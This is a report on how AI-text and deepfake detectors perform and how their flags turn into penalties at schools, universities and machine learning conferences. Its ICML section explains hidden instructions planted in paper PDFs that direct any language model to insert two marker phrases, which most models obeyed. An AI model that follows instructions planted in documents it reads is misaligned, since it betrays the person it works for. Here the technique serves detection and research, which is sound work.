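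People do somewhat better on video, at least when they know to look for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports 51% accuracy among people who had no warning that some videos might be deepfakes, compared with the 66% in Groh and colleagues' experiment. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested 110 people on two collections of 40 videos. Participants were right 63.3% and 59.5% of the time on first viewing, while detectors had scored 87.5% to 97.5% on the first collection. After learning the correct answer for every video, participants judged the same videos again and reached only about 68%. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

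The mistakes people make depend on who is watching and under what conditions. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) found that crowd workers rarely called authentic videos manipulated but missed many fakes. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing participants wrongly rejected 29.7% of authentic clips, compared with 11.2% for hearing participants. The hearing group was right 88% of the time overall, which shows how much results vary between collections of videos. In Groh and colleagues' study, recruited participants became more likely to call any video fake as they watched more, and making people angry lowered their accuracy on real videos by about five percentage points.

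People can judge unfamiliar material more accurately than software can. In *Warning*, a study of speech deepfakes, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips. Detectors separated real from fake speech perfectly on material like their training data, but on other material their AUROC was 0.25, where chance is 0.5. Giving up a detector could therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on the detector and the material.

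### What a human reviewer adds

Requiring a human to make the final decision protects people only if the reviewer can tell correct flags from false ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, a detector correctly flagged 900 AI users and wrongly flagged 90 honest students. The table compares three reviewers. The second has only the prose to go on and is right 51% of the time. The third has other evidence, such as drafts and an interview, and upholds 80% of correct flags and 5% of false ones.

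| Reviewer | AI users penalized | Honest students penalized | Honest share of those penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 900 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Judges only the prose | 459 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Has other evidence | 720 | 4 or 5 | 0.6% |

The second reviewer spares about half of the honest students but also about half of the AI users, as a coin toss would. In practice she might do worse, because the human essays that a detector flags tend to resemble AI writing and may well look suspicious to her too.

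Participants in Groh and colleagues' study had to answer before they saw the model's prediction. They spent a median of 22 seconds on that answer and 3 seconds deciding whether to change it. But a reviewer who opens a file already marked "98% AI" may never form her own opinion. Reviewers may also know little about the tool. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes students having to explain detectors' limits to the school staff judging them.

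Schools can collect other evidence before a dispute arises. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends combining take-home assignments with supervised writing so that instructors can compare the two. The comparison isn't conclusive, since people write differently under time pressure, but it gives the reviewer evidence besides the flagged essay. Newsrooms have more evidence to draw on. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes verification that combines technical analysis with a file's first appearance online, its metadata and independent reporting.

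### Showing uncertainty or reasons

Information about a detector's accuracy can change how much people rely on it, but the effects in these experiments were modest. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' study adjusted "lie" verdicts by 17 points when the AI was right 89% of the time, and by only 5 points more, 22, when it was right 54% of the time and therefore nearly useless. Showing the confidence of each verdict can mislead people when the detector gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, as the model did for the Kim video.

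*Show, Don't TELL* proposes giving users readable reasons for each verdict so they can make up their own minds. Whether this helps probably depends on how easily people can check the reasons. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand. People also engaged with explanations more often when better performance earned a larger reward. People have little incentive to check an explanation if the effort outweighs the harm a mistake would do.

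A reader can check in a few minutes whether a cited book exists, but she can't check a claim that a phrase is typical of AI unless she knows how often people use it too. A list of such phrases could make a false accusation more convincing. Teaching people to question explanations may not be enough. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 people used an AI to help them identify fake reviews, a task that only resembles detecting AI text. Training them to find flaws in the AI's explanations did not improve their judgment of when to rely on it.

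Explanations from other people have shown more promise. In *Collab*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets viewers mark the part of a video that looks manipulated, state their confidence and add an explanation. In a week-long study of 90 people, those who saw a merged summary of their peers' marks identified deepfakes with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for those whose version did not merge them. Each mark points viewers to a specific part of the video that they can check for themselves.

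## How a flag becomes a penalty in schools and universities

An instructor who trusts a detector's score can ask the student about it, lower her grade or report her for misconduct. How much a false flag harms an honest student depends largely on the institution's procedures and on when someone first looks for evidence besides the score.

### From submission to penalty

At many universities, a student uploads her essay to the course website, Turnitin's software scans it, and the instructor receives a percentage that the student may never see. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors at Washington State University, gives this as one reason for canceling the tool. Students there didn't know that Turnitin had flagged their work, so they couldn't raise the problem with the instructor first.

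The process after a flag varies by university. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* requires an instructor who suspects misconduct to gather the evidence, notify the student of the allegation and try to meet them. If the instructor then thinks a violation is more likely than not, a report goes to a central office, and the student can appeal to a hearing board. At Australian Catholic University, according to its *Introducing SAMMS*, a lecturer lodges the case online and an academic integrity officer investigates it. Penalties there range from compulsory training or a lower mark to a zero for the whole unit and, in extremely serious cases, a revoked degree.

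The uncertainty in the score can be lost as a case moves from the lecturer to the student's record. Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff that the percentage was the share of the work that the tool had identified as AI-written "with 98 per cent confidence". A lecturer could easily take this to mean that the tool is wrong about only one student in 50. The lecturer's report may then give the percentage and a conclusion but no error rate. The officer investigates this as an allegation, which the student has to answer. If she loses, her record shows a violation with no sign of how uncertain the score was.

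A "more likely than not" standard of proof doesn't account for the uncertainty of a flag. A flag's reliability depends on how many students use AI, so the same flag could meet the standard in one class and fail it in another. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* points out that a hearing board can't tell which class it is dealing with.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In January 2026 a New York judge overturned Adelphi University's finding against a student whose essay Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) describes how the score led the university to find a violation.

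Orion Newby, who is autistic, entered Adelphi in August 2024 and joined Bridges, its support program for students with autism and related conditions. On 7 November he submitted a world history essay that he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. Ten days later his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero. When they met on 20 November, Oelze asked whether Newby had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text. Oelze reported that Newby denied using AI to fabricate the essay but said he had used Grammarly. But Newby maintained that he had told Oelze about grammatical help from a tutor, according to Newsday.

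Oelze filed a violation report the same day. It cited Turnitin's score, which is an estimate, and stated as fact that the essay had "been produced by artificial intelligence". The report gave no details of how Turnitin arrived at the score, according to the LongIsland.com article *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Oelze also gave other reasons, including that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. He recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity.

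Newby objected in writing. His parents had run the essay through ZeroGPT and Grammarly's detector, and he reported that both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, notified him that Oelze "has found you responsible". Newby had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would block his registration for classes.

The notice apparently surprised Oelze. The next day he emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to "make their own decision". He added that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default "unless you contest the claim again". By his account, he had reported a suspicion for others to judge, but the notice presented it as his finding.

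Newby appealed on 5 December, objecting that he had not received a fair hearing or an adviser of his choice. LaCombe denied the appeal two days later, writing that a faculty group had reviewed the report and found that Oelze's evidence met their standards. The workshop was a mild penalty, but a second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby's mother told Newsday that this left the family no choice but to sue, and that they spent six figures on legal costs.

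In court, Adelphi called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and argued that Oelze had also relied on his experience of grading thousands of papers. Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and the denial of the appeal, and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Adelphi had also failed to give Newby the adviser that its code of conduct promised, and LaCombe had not considered the results from the two other detectors. LaCombe had also ruled on an appeal against his own decision, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

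CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat. Marber also didn't decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. In such cases, New York courts consider only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. A student with the same score might have had a harder time challenging a university whose rules promise students less. Other courts don't have to follow the decision because it comes from a trial court.

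LaCombe should have considered the other detectors' results, but they may not have been strong evidence. If a detector misses half of all AI text and passes nearly all human text, a clean result only halves the odds that AI wrote the essay. An accused student can also try several detectors and submit only the favorable results.

A university can win such a case without using a detector. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guidance for universities, contrasts Newby's case with that of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled for allegedly using AI in an exam. The evidence was that his answers didn't match his earlier writing and contained ideas the course hadn't covered. In October 2025 a federal court dismissed his lawsuit because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. In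 both cases the court examined the hearing and left the university to decide who wrote the text.

### Turnitin's advice and why practice departs from it

Turnitin warns that its score should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student" and calls for "further scrutiny and human judgment", according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

Many universities have rules like the University at Buffalo's, which require instructors to have evidence beyond a detector's result. But a senior there still had to defend herself when she was accused of cheating on three assignments because of Turnitin's findings. She proved that she had not cheated and then started a petition against the software, which drew more than 1,000 signatures.

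Such a rule can fail to prevent an accusation because nobody applies it until the hearing. Davis reports that at Washington State, a third of the AI cases that went before the hearing board between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result came without supporting evidence. The board followed the rule, but by then each of these students had already been accused and had to appeal. The figure also leaves out students who never appealed. Some of their instructors may have relied on the score alone too, and those findings would have stood.

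An instructor can also easily find something to add to the score so that it is no longer the "sole" basis for a penalty. For example, the instructor can say that the essay doesn't sound like the student, but this is useful evidence only if the instructor knows the student's earlier work and noticed the difference before seeing the score.

Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism detectors, notes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that better evidence is hard to get because AI text has no source to match. When one ACU student asked for more evidence, he received his original assignment, which was the same as the AI report but without the highlighting.

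Staff may not have time to look for better evidence than a detector's flag. At the University of Melbourne, a Turnitin result alone can't substantiate misconduct, but the student union, UMSU, describes a widening gap between policy and practice and says tutors are increasingly expected to carry out a "human investigation". In the United States, many part-time instructors earn about $2,000 per class, and Britt Paris of the American Association of University Professors told Newsday that AI has already increased their workload.

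Some universities have deliberately gone against the spirit of Turnitin's advice. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, a 2026 opinion article in Times Higher Education, reports that some set explicit score thresholds above which disciplinary action may follow.

### The figures from Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

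If the total of 6,000 is right, ACU dismissed about 1,500 cases, of which between 900 and 1,500 concerned AI, since at most 600 concerned something else. If ACU is right that the total is too high, so are these numbers. They don't measure false accusations exactly, because the university may have dropped some cases against guilty students for lack of evidence. Nobody has published how many of the cases began with a detector.

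The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If only 600 referrals concerned anything other than AI, at most 600 confirmed breaches were unrelated to AI. AI accounted for about half of the confirmed breaches, so the total was at most about 1,200. Even with the 1,500 dismissals included, about 3,300 cases remain unexplained. Either many cases ended in a lesser outcome or were still open, or at least one published figure is wrong.

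Australian Catholic University (ACU) seems to have been less strict in practice than its policy required. In May 2024, it told staff not to refer a student based on Turnitin's score alone. By August, ACU's *Turnitin enhanced similarity report* warned that the university would dismiss any case without other signs of AI use. Broadley said that the university dismissed such cases immediately. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that it regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone, and students described waiting months for a decision.

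The delay could itself be a penalty. A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months for ACU to clear her, and during that time her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this contributed to her losing a graduate job. A paramedic student whose essay had received a detector score of 84% handed over dozens of pages of evidence. Integrity officers had asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. Broadley said this practice has ended. She acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely and said the university regretted the effect on some students.

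Lucie Vágnerová, a consultant who advises accused students in the United States, told The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* that many sleep badly and have to seek counseling during their cases, which often last weeks or months. She probably sees the most distressed students. The same article describes Marley Stevens, a University of North Georgia student who used Grammarly on a paper, had it flagged in October 2023, and lost her scholarship.

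### Grades lost or withheld without a hearing

An instructor can also withhold or lower a grade without opening a misconduct case. In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University–Commerce, copied his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He then told the class that everyone would receive an "X", meaning incomplete, according to an email obtained by The Washington Post. Many of the students had just attended their graduation ceremony.

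The local public radio station KETR (2023) reported that Mumm told students that some of them would fail because ChatGPT had indicated that their work wasn't original. They protested, and two days later the university announced that nobody would fail. Some students sent in timestamps from Google Docs to prove they had written their essays, according to The Hill's *Professor attempts to fail students after falsely accusing them of using ChatGPT* (2023). Texas A&M University-Commerce confirmed that some students had temporary "X" grades but said the affair had not kept anyone from graduating. Several students had already cleared their names, and Mumm later reversed his position.

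A chatbot can make up its answer to such a question, but Mumm treated ChatGPT's answers as proof, so his students had to disprove them. The dispute ended within days, probably because it involved a whole class of graduating seniors and drew national attention. A student who faces the same accusation alone has much less leverage.

Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a public high school in Maryland, told NPR that she was accused of using AI on three assignments in two classes in the fall of 2025. For one of them, a piece about the music she listens to, a teacher sent her a screenshot from a detection program showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. She denied it and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade.

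If the figure was a probability, the program had rated her work as more likely human than not. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told NPR that his company's scores under 50% mean this. The teacher seems to have treated any sizable number as grounds for an accusation.

Ostovitz's mother met the teacher in mid-November, about two months later. The teacher reported never having seen the message and, according to the mother, no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI. The school district doesn't pay for detection software and advises teachers not to rely on it, so the teacher had used the tool without the district's involvement. In a national poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, more than 40% of grade 6 to 12 teachers said they had used a detector in the previous school year.

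### Students whom nobody has accused

Detectors can also affect students who are never accused. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. When asked what made them less likely to use AI in their studies, 42% chose the risk that their institution would accuse them of cheating, down from 53% a year earlier.

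Some of the 42% may have been thinking of uses that would break the rules, and for them the threat of an accusation was working as intended. The figure therefore doesn't measure fear of a false accusation. The evidence about honest students comes from written comments, in which several respondents worried about being falsely accused. One, who reported never having used AI to write an assignment, described a "constant worry" about being flagged by detectors. Another described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays". The comments show that some students have this fear, but not how common it is.

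Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors before she hands it in. She rewrites any sentence they mark as possibly AI-generated, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. *AI detection pushed my students to use AI*, a writing instructor's essay in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, argues that students learn from detectors to treat writing as a performance to manage. The instructor sees this even among native English speakers, whose polished prose has started to look suspect. A student who replaces the right word with a plainer one to avoid a flag makes her essay slightly worse, and misconduct statistics don't include that harm.

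Other students document their work in case someone accuses them. A lawyer quoted by ABA Journal advises them to keep their search history and a paper trail of their edits. Such records can be decisive. A law student accused of using AI on an appellate brief had eight weeks of documentation and instructor feedback, and her school dismissed the case. But collecting records takes time, and the University of Kentucky warns that requiring students to submit them can distract from the learning an assignment is meant to assess.

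### The case for detection

Schools have good reason to look for AI use. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 94% of students had used generative AI for help with assessed work. Most of this probably wasn't cheating, since the most common uses were explaining concepts and summarizing articles, and some courses encourage or require AI. But 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024, and 25% said they had generated text and edited it before including it. These are percentages of students who had ever done so, not of essays, and students may underreport behavior that could get them into trouble.

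Turnitin's figures suggest that heavy AI use is common in Australian universities. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports that Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of submissions between October 2025 and April 2026, and rated 10% as more than 80% AI-written. These figures come from the detector itself, so they can't confirm its accuracy. Still, if its false positive rate is close to the 1% maximum Turnitin claims, false flags can't explain most of that 10%.

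Unchecked cheating harms honest students too. One respondent to the HEPI survey complained that classmates who used AI were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". When students compete for scholarships or jobs on their grades, undeserved marks put honest students at a disadvantage. They also give employers and later teachers less reason to trust grades. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, considers it difficult to establish AI use with much certainty, but he told Newsday that letting students get away with it would be "very counterproductive".

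A detector can help a teacher decide where to look. John Grady, who teaches at a high school near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score exceeds 50%, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. He talks to the student only if the history looks suspicious, so he usually has evidence from outside the text before he says anything. He told NPR that about 75% of students who used AI admit it, and he lets them rewrite the essay for less credit. That estimate is informal, and an innocent student might accept a rewrite to avoid an argument.

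Removing detectors wouldn't end false accusations, because instructors would still have suspicions. The University of Minnesota expelled Yang without using a detector as evidence. In explaining why Washington State canceled its detector, Davis also cites research in which even human experts wrongly identified at least 4% of human texts as AI-written. A good detector could protect some students from a mistaken suspicion if instructors took its "human" verdicts as seriously as its flags.

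### Universities that have switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee was among the first to turn off Turnitin's detector, in August 2023. It had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year, so a false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 false flags. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a post by the founder of an education technology company, recounts the decision. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) lists several other universities that did the same, and Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) announces the end of the university's entire contract with Turnitin.

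| University | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt (US) | August 2023 | Turned off Turnitin's detector |
| UCLA and UC San Diego (US) | 2024 | Decided against AI detection |
| Australian Catholic University | March 2025 | Dropped Turnitin's detector as ineffective |
| Waterloo (Canada) | September 2025 | Dropped Turnitin's detector, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations |
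| Curtin (Australia) | January 2026 | Dropped AI detection |
| Washington State (US) | February 2026 | Canceled Turnitin's detector but kept its plagiarism checker |
| Capilano (Canada) | April 2026 | Ended its entire Turnitin license, citing cost, privacy, equity and effectiveness |

Davis names six more American universities that have banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, including UC Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (October 2026) described a wider move away from detectors in the United States. British universities had not followed as of July, according to HEPI.

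Washington State made the same calculation as Vanderbilt. It had used Turnitin on 148,547 assessments in the fall of 2024, so a false positive rate of 1% implied about 1,485 false flags. This is a maximum, because only human-written work can be falsely flagged. At the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram advertises, the maximum would be about 15. A better detector would therefore weaken Washington State's first reason for canceling, but not the university's other objections, that students couldn't see the result and that instructors were bringing cases with no other evidence.

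Canceling a license doesn't stop an instructor from pasting an essay into a free detector. Davis warns that doing so could violate students' privacy and intellectual property rights, and repeats that no detector's result can be the only support for a misconduct case. Some faculty at Washington State were unhappy that the university canceled the tool mid-semester with very little warning. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, the WSU Faculty Senate asks how faculty could have more say in such decisions.

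The main replacement for AI detectors is a different kind of assessment. Washington State points its instructors to the University of Sydney's "two-lane" system, which separates secure assessments from those in which students may use AI. Some American instructors have gone back to handwritten exams or introduced oral ones, according to Steptoe. HEPI recommends having students submit work in stages and defend it aloud. In the UK, 65% of the students surveyed by Stephenson and Armstrong agreed that their institution had changed its assessments a lot in response to AI.

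Research for England's higher education regulator in November 2026 supports this approach. Goldbach reports that the research found students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. A perfect detector would catch students who broke the rules, but it wouldn't show what they had learned or help where the rules allow AI.

The new assessments also have drawbacks. The University of Kentucky advises that direct observation is the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI, but that it doesn't suit every assignment. A supervised exam can't easily replace a month-long research paper, and checking work in stages takes instructors' time. A few students in the HEPI survey complained that their exams and assignments had become harder.

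Disputes at ACU have continued since the university dropped the detector. Six months later, in September 2025, one student posted, "Apparently I've used AI to create someone's heart rate".

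## Detector verdicts at conferences, publishers and platforms

While several universities gave up AI detectors in 2026, some machine learning conferences began using them to enforce rules on AI writing. The best documented case is the Position Paper Track of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Position papers argue for a point of view and need not report experiments. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), the track's chairs explain why they "desk-rejected" 178 submissions, or rejected them without review.

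### How the NeurIPS chairs measured AI writing

Authors could use AI in their research, but could use it on the text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs then ran the 969 submissions through Pangram 3.3.2.

Pangram split each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gave each window a number between 0 and 1. It flagged windows with numbers above 0.75, and the paper's score was the percentage of its windows flagged. The chairs warn that a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote all the text. On this first run, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%.

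The chairs describe each window's score as the probability that the window contains AI text. But since version 3.0, Pangram's score has estimated how heavily AI changed the text. If the chairs' version used that scale, a cutoff of 0.75 could flag an author who wrote every paragraph and then had a chatbot rework the wording. The chairs class heavy line editing as only borderline permissible.

They were surprised by the 28.2% and looked for false positives. As a control, they tested 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability whose papers resemble position papers. All of these predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher.

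Long windows can also exaggerate AI use. If AI wrote 100 words in every 300, Pangram might flag every long window and score the paper at 100%, while windows of 100 words would give a score of about 33%. When the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

Part of that fall occurred because the shorter windows gave Pangram less text to analyze. The chairs used ChatGPT to generate ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones. If the 42.7% had all been papers like these, about 30% of submissions would still have scored at least 90%. The real figure was much lower, which suggests that many submissions mixed human and AI text.

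In another check, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it in ways the policy allowed and in ways it banned. Pangram flagged none of the permissible versions, such as proofread passages, but flagged clearly impermissible ones, such as passages GPT-5.5 wrote from a one-sentence plan. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of permissible edits would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in ten.

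### Rejection at 50% for authors who declared no AI use

The chairs used the shorter windows for their decisions and combined the scores with other information about the authors.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejection, no appeal |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another desk rejection | 79 | Rejection, no appeal |
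| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejection, no appeal |
| 80% to under 90% | None | 123 | Request for evidence |

The 77 cases in the first row were decided on Pangram's score alone. The second row also required another desk rejection, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because that rejection could itself be based on Pangram's score, and false flags tend to recur on the same person's writing. An honest author could also have her paper rejected because a co-author had a different paper rejected.

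The third row is the hardest to defend. If an author used no AI, truthfully said so, and had half of her windows wrongly flagged, the chairs would reject her paper with no appeal. If she had declared some AI use, the same score would have had no consequence, and even at 85% she could have submitted evidence. About 600 papers scored at least 50%, and the chairs acted against 301 of them. The other 300 or so must have avoided action because their authors had declared AI use and the papers scored below 80%.

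The rule makes sense as a penalty for lying, since concealing AI use is worse than admitting it. But a declaration of no AI use is a lie only if Pangram is right, and the declaration is, if anything, evidence that Pangram is wrong. Suppose nine in ten authors who used no AI make this declaration, along with three in ten who used it heavily. The declaration should then cut the odds of heavy AI use to a third of what they were, yet the chairs' rule lowered the score needed for rejection.

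There were probably few such authors, since Pangram seldom flags human text and would have to misjudge half of a paper's windows to flag it wrongly. Still, finding no false flags in a control of 159 papers is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 papers in 969. The published control also used longer windows than the decisions did, and detectors tend to make more mistakes on short passages. Running the same 159 papers through the shorter, 100-word windows would have tested the procedure the chairs applied.

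### The burden of proof and the missing appeal results

The chairs mainly argue that the burden of checking AI text should fall on authors who use AI extensively. Such text can be slick while departing from what its authors meant, and a reviewer then has to do checks the authors may have skipped. The finished paper often doesn't show whether its authors used AI carefully, and the chairs consider it inappropriate to give the research community the work of finding out.

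The 123 authors who were asked for evidence had until 15 June to supply an online version history. They had to identify a version from before any AI editing, another from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

An author who had used no AI could not have met these requirements as written, because she would have had no AI-edited version to show. The chairs said they might consider "well-motivated equivalents", which could have covered her. But the original policy hadn't told authors to keep a version history, so someone who wrote in a single local file might have had little to offer. The chairs expect such audit trails to become standard.

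The results of these appeals don't appear to be public. NeurIPS's June 2026 newsletter repeats the numbers of rejections and requests but doesn't give the outcomes. If most of the 123 produced convincing histories, the 80% threshold was too low, and some of the 178 who could not appeal had probably complied too. If few did, that would support the chairs, although some authors may have withdrawn to avoid the work.

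Even a perfect detector would leave open whether rejecting the paper was a good decision. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, uses a simple model to explain why. Type A authors do much of their own writing, Type B authors let AI do much of the thinking and writing, and Type C authors have their own ideas but let AI write them up. If Pangram catches nearly all AI text and flags almost no human text, then

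P(B given a flag) ≈ share of B ÷ (share of B + share of C)

The detector almost never flags Type A, so the calculation can ignore it. If 40% of authors are Type A, 40% are Type B and 20% are Type C, a flagged paper has a two-thirds chance of coming from Type B. Jessica then supposes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one, which makes rejection worthwhile only if that chance exceeds two-thirds. Here it is exactly two-thirds. If Type C rises to 25% and Type A falls to 35%, the chance falls to 62% and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

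Jessica acknowledges that the shares are guesses. The NeurIPS policy banned what Type C authors do, so rejecting their papers wasn't a mistake under the rules. But the model gives reason to doubt that the rule serves its purpose of protecting reviewers from unreliable work. Jessica thinks the flood of questionable AI papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI.

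### Hidden phrases at ICML

Another large machine learning conference, ICML, desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 of its reviewers had used a language model to review other people's papers after agreeing not to. These were "reciprocal reviewers," authors whom ICML asks to review as well as submit.

ICML's *LLM Policy* placed reviewers under one of two policies. Policy A prohibits language models at any stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers, while Policy B allows limited use. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke Policy A in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews.

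The organizers used hidden instructions rather than a general AI detector. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A human reader would not normally see the instruction. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, the two phrases usually appeared in the review.

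The random choice of phrases makes a match strong evidence. If a person's review contained ten of the dictionary's phrases, the chance that they included both of the paper's hidden phrases would be about one in 300 million. A classifier's false positive rate depends on how the accused person writes, but here the organizers controlled the randomness. A reviewer with a plain or formulaic style might use more of the dictionary's phrases than average, but she would have no reason to pick the two hidden in that paper.

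Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. This number matches the false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram advertises, but the claim is much stronger because it covers all those reviews together. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews. A detector with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per review could wrongly flag about eight if it checked them all.

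A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and quoted its phrases to complain about it. After the rejections, some reviewers wrote to the organizers and accepted responsibility, which is further evidence that the method worked.

The method misses many violations. Most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the technique was public for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could remove the instruction or reword the output. The penalty also affected co-authors who had not written the offending review. ICML removed the violating reviews too, and expelled 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

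NeurIPS later hid instructions in its own papers, and this version seems to have been weaker. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) lists "The claims of the paper" among the telltale phrases, which a human reviewer could easily write unprompted. One researcher, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. Another, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate AI reviewers. He withdrew the flag after finding a similar prompt in a second paper. When reviewers asked about the prompts, the organizers told them not to penalize the papers, but reviewers who noticed and didn't ask may have penalized them.

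### Reading the paper and questioning its authors

An ICML workshop used Pangram differently from the NeurIPS chairs. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) describe running two automated screens on 801 submissions, one for heavily AI-generated abstracts and one for invented references. One of the three then reviewed every flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59, all because the abstract was incomprehensible or the citations were egregiously fabricated. A wrongly flagged paper would not have been desk-rejected as long as its abstract made sense and its references existed.

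A later analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the scores are related to paper quality. Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text in over 90% of the papers that the workshop chose as spotlights, and rejected papers had the highest scores. This is a correlation, and reviewers may mark papers down because they dislike AI prose. Arditi and colleagues also raise the possibility of publishing detection scores alongside every submission and its authors' names, including rejected ones. A false flag would then affect authors for much longer than a private rejection does.

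ICLR, a third machine learning conference, says it will desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed AI use. It notes that such use often leads to false claims and invented references, which an editor can check without a detector.

Another option is to question the authors. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an experiment at the machine learning journal TMLR. In August, its co-editor Nihar Shah, who also worked on the ICML case, picked ten papers due for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy, one missed the meeting, and seven met him. Three of the seven couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. The journal rejected all ten papers.

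Shah's questions tested whether authors understood their work, which is closer to what a journal needs to know than who chose the words. A Type C author could pass, while a Type B author would probably fail. Because all ten papers were already headed for rejection, the experiment doesn't show how often authors would fail when questioned about ordinary submissions. An editor needed up to seven meetings to settle ten papers, so the method would be hard to extend to the 301 that NeurIPS acted on.

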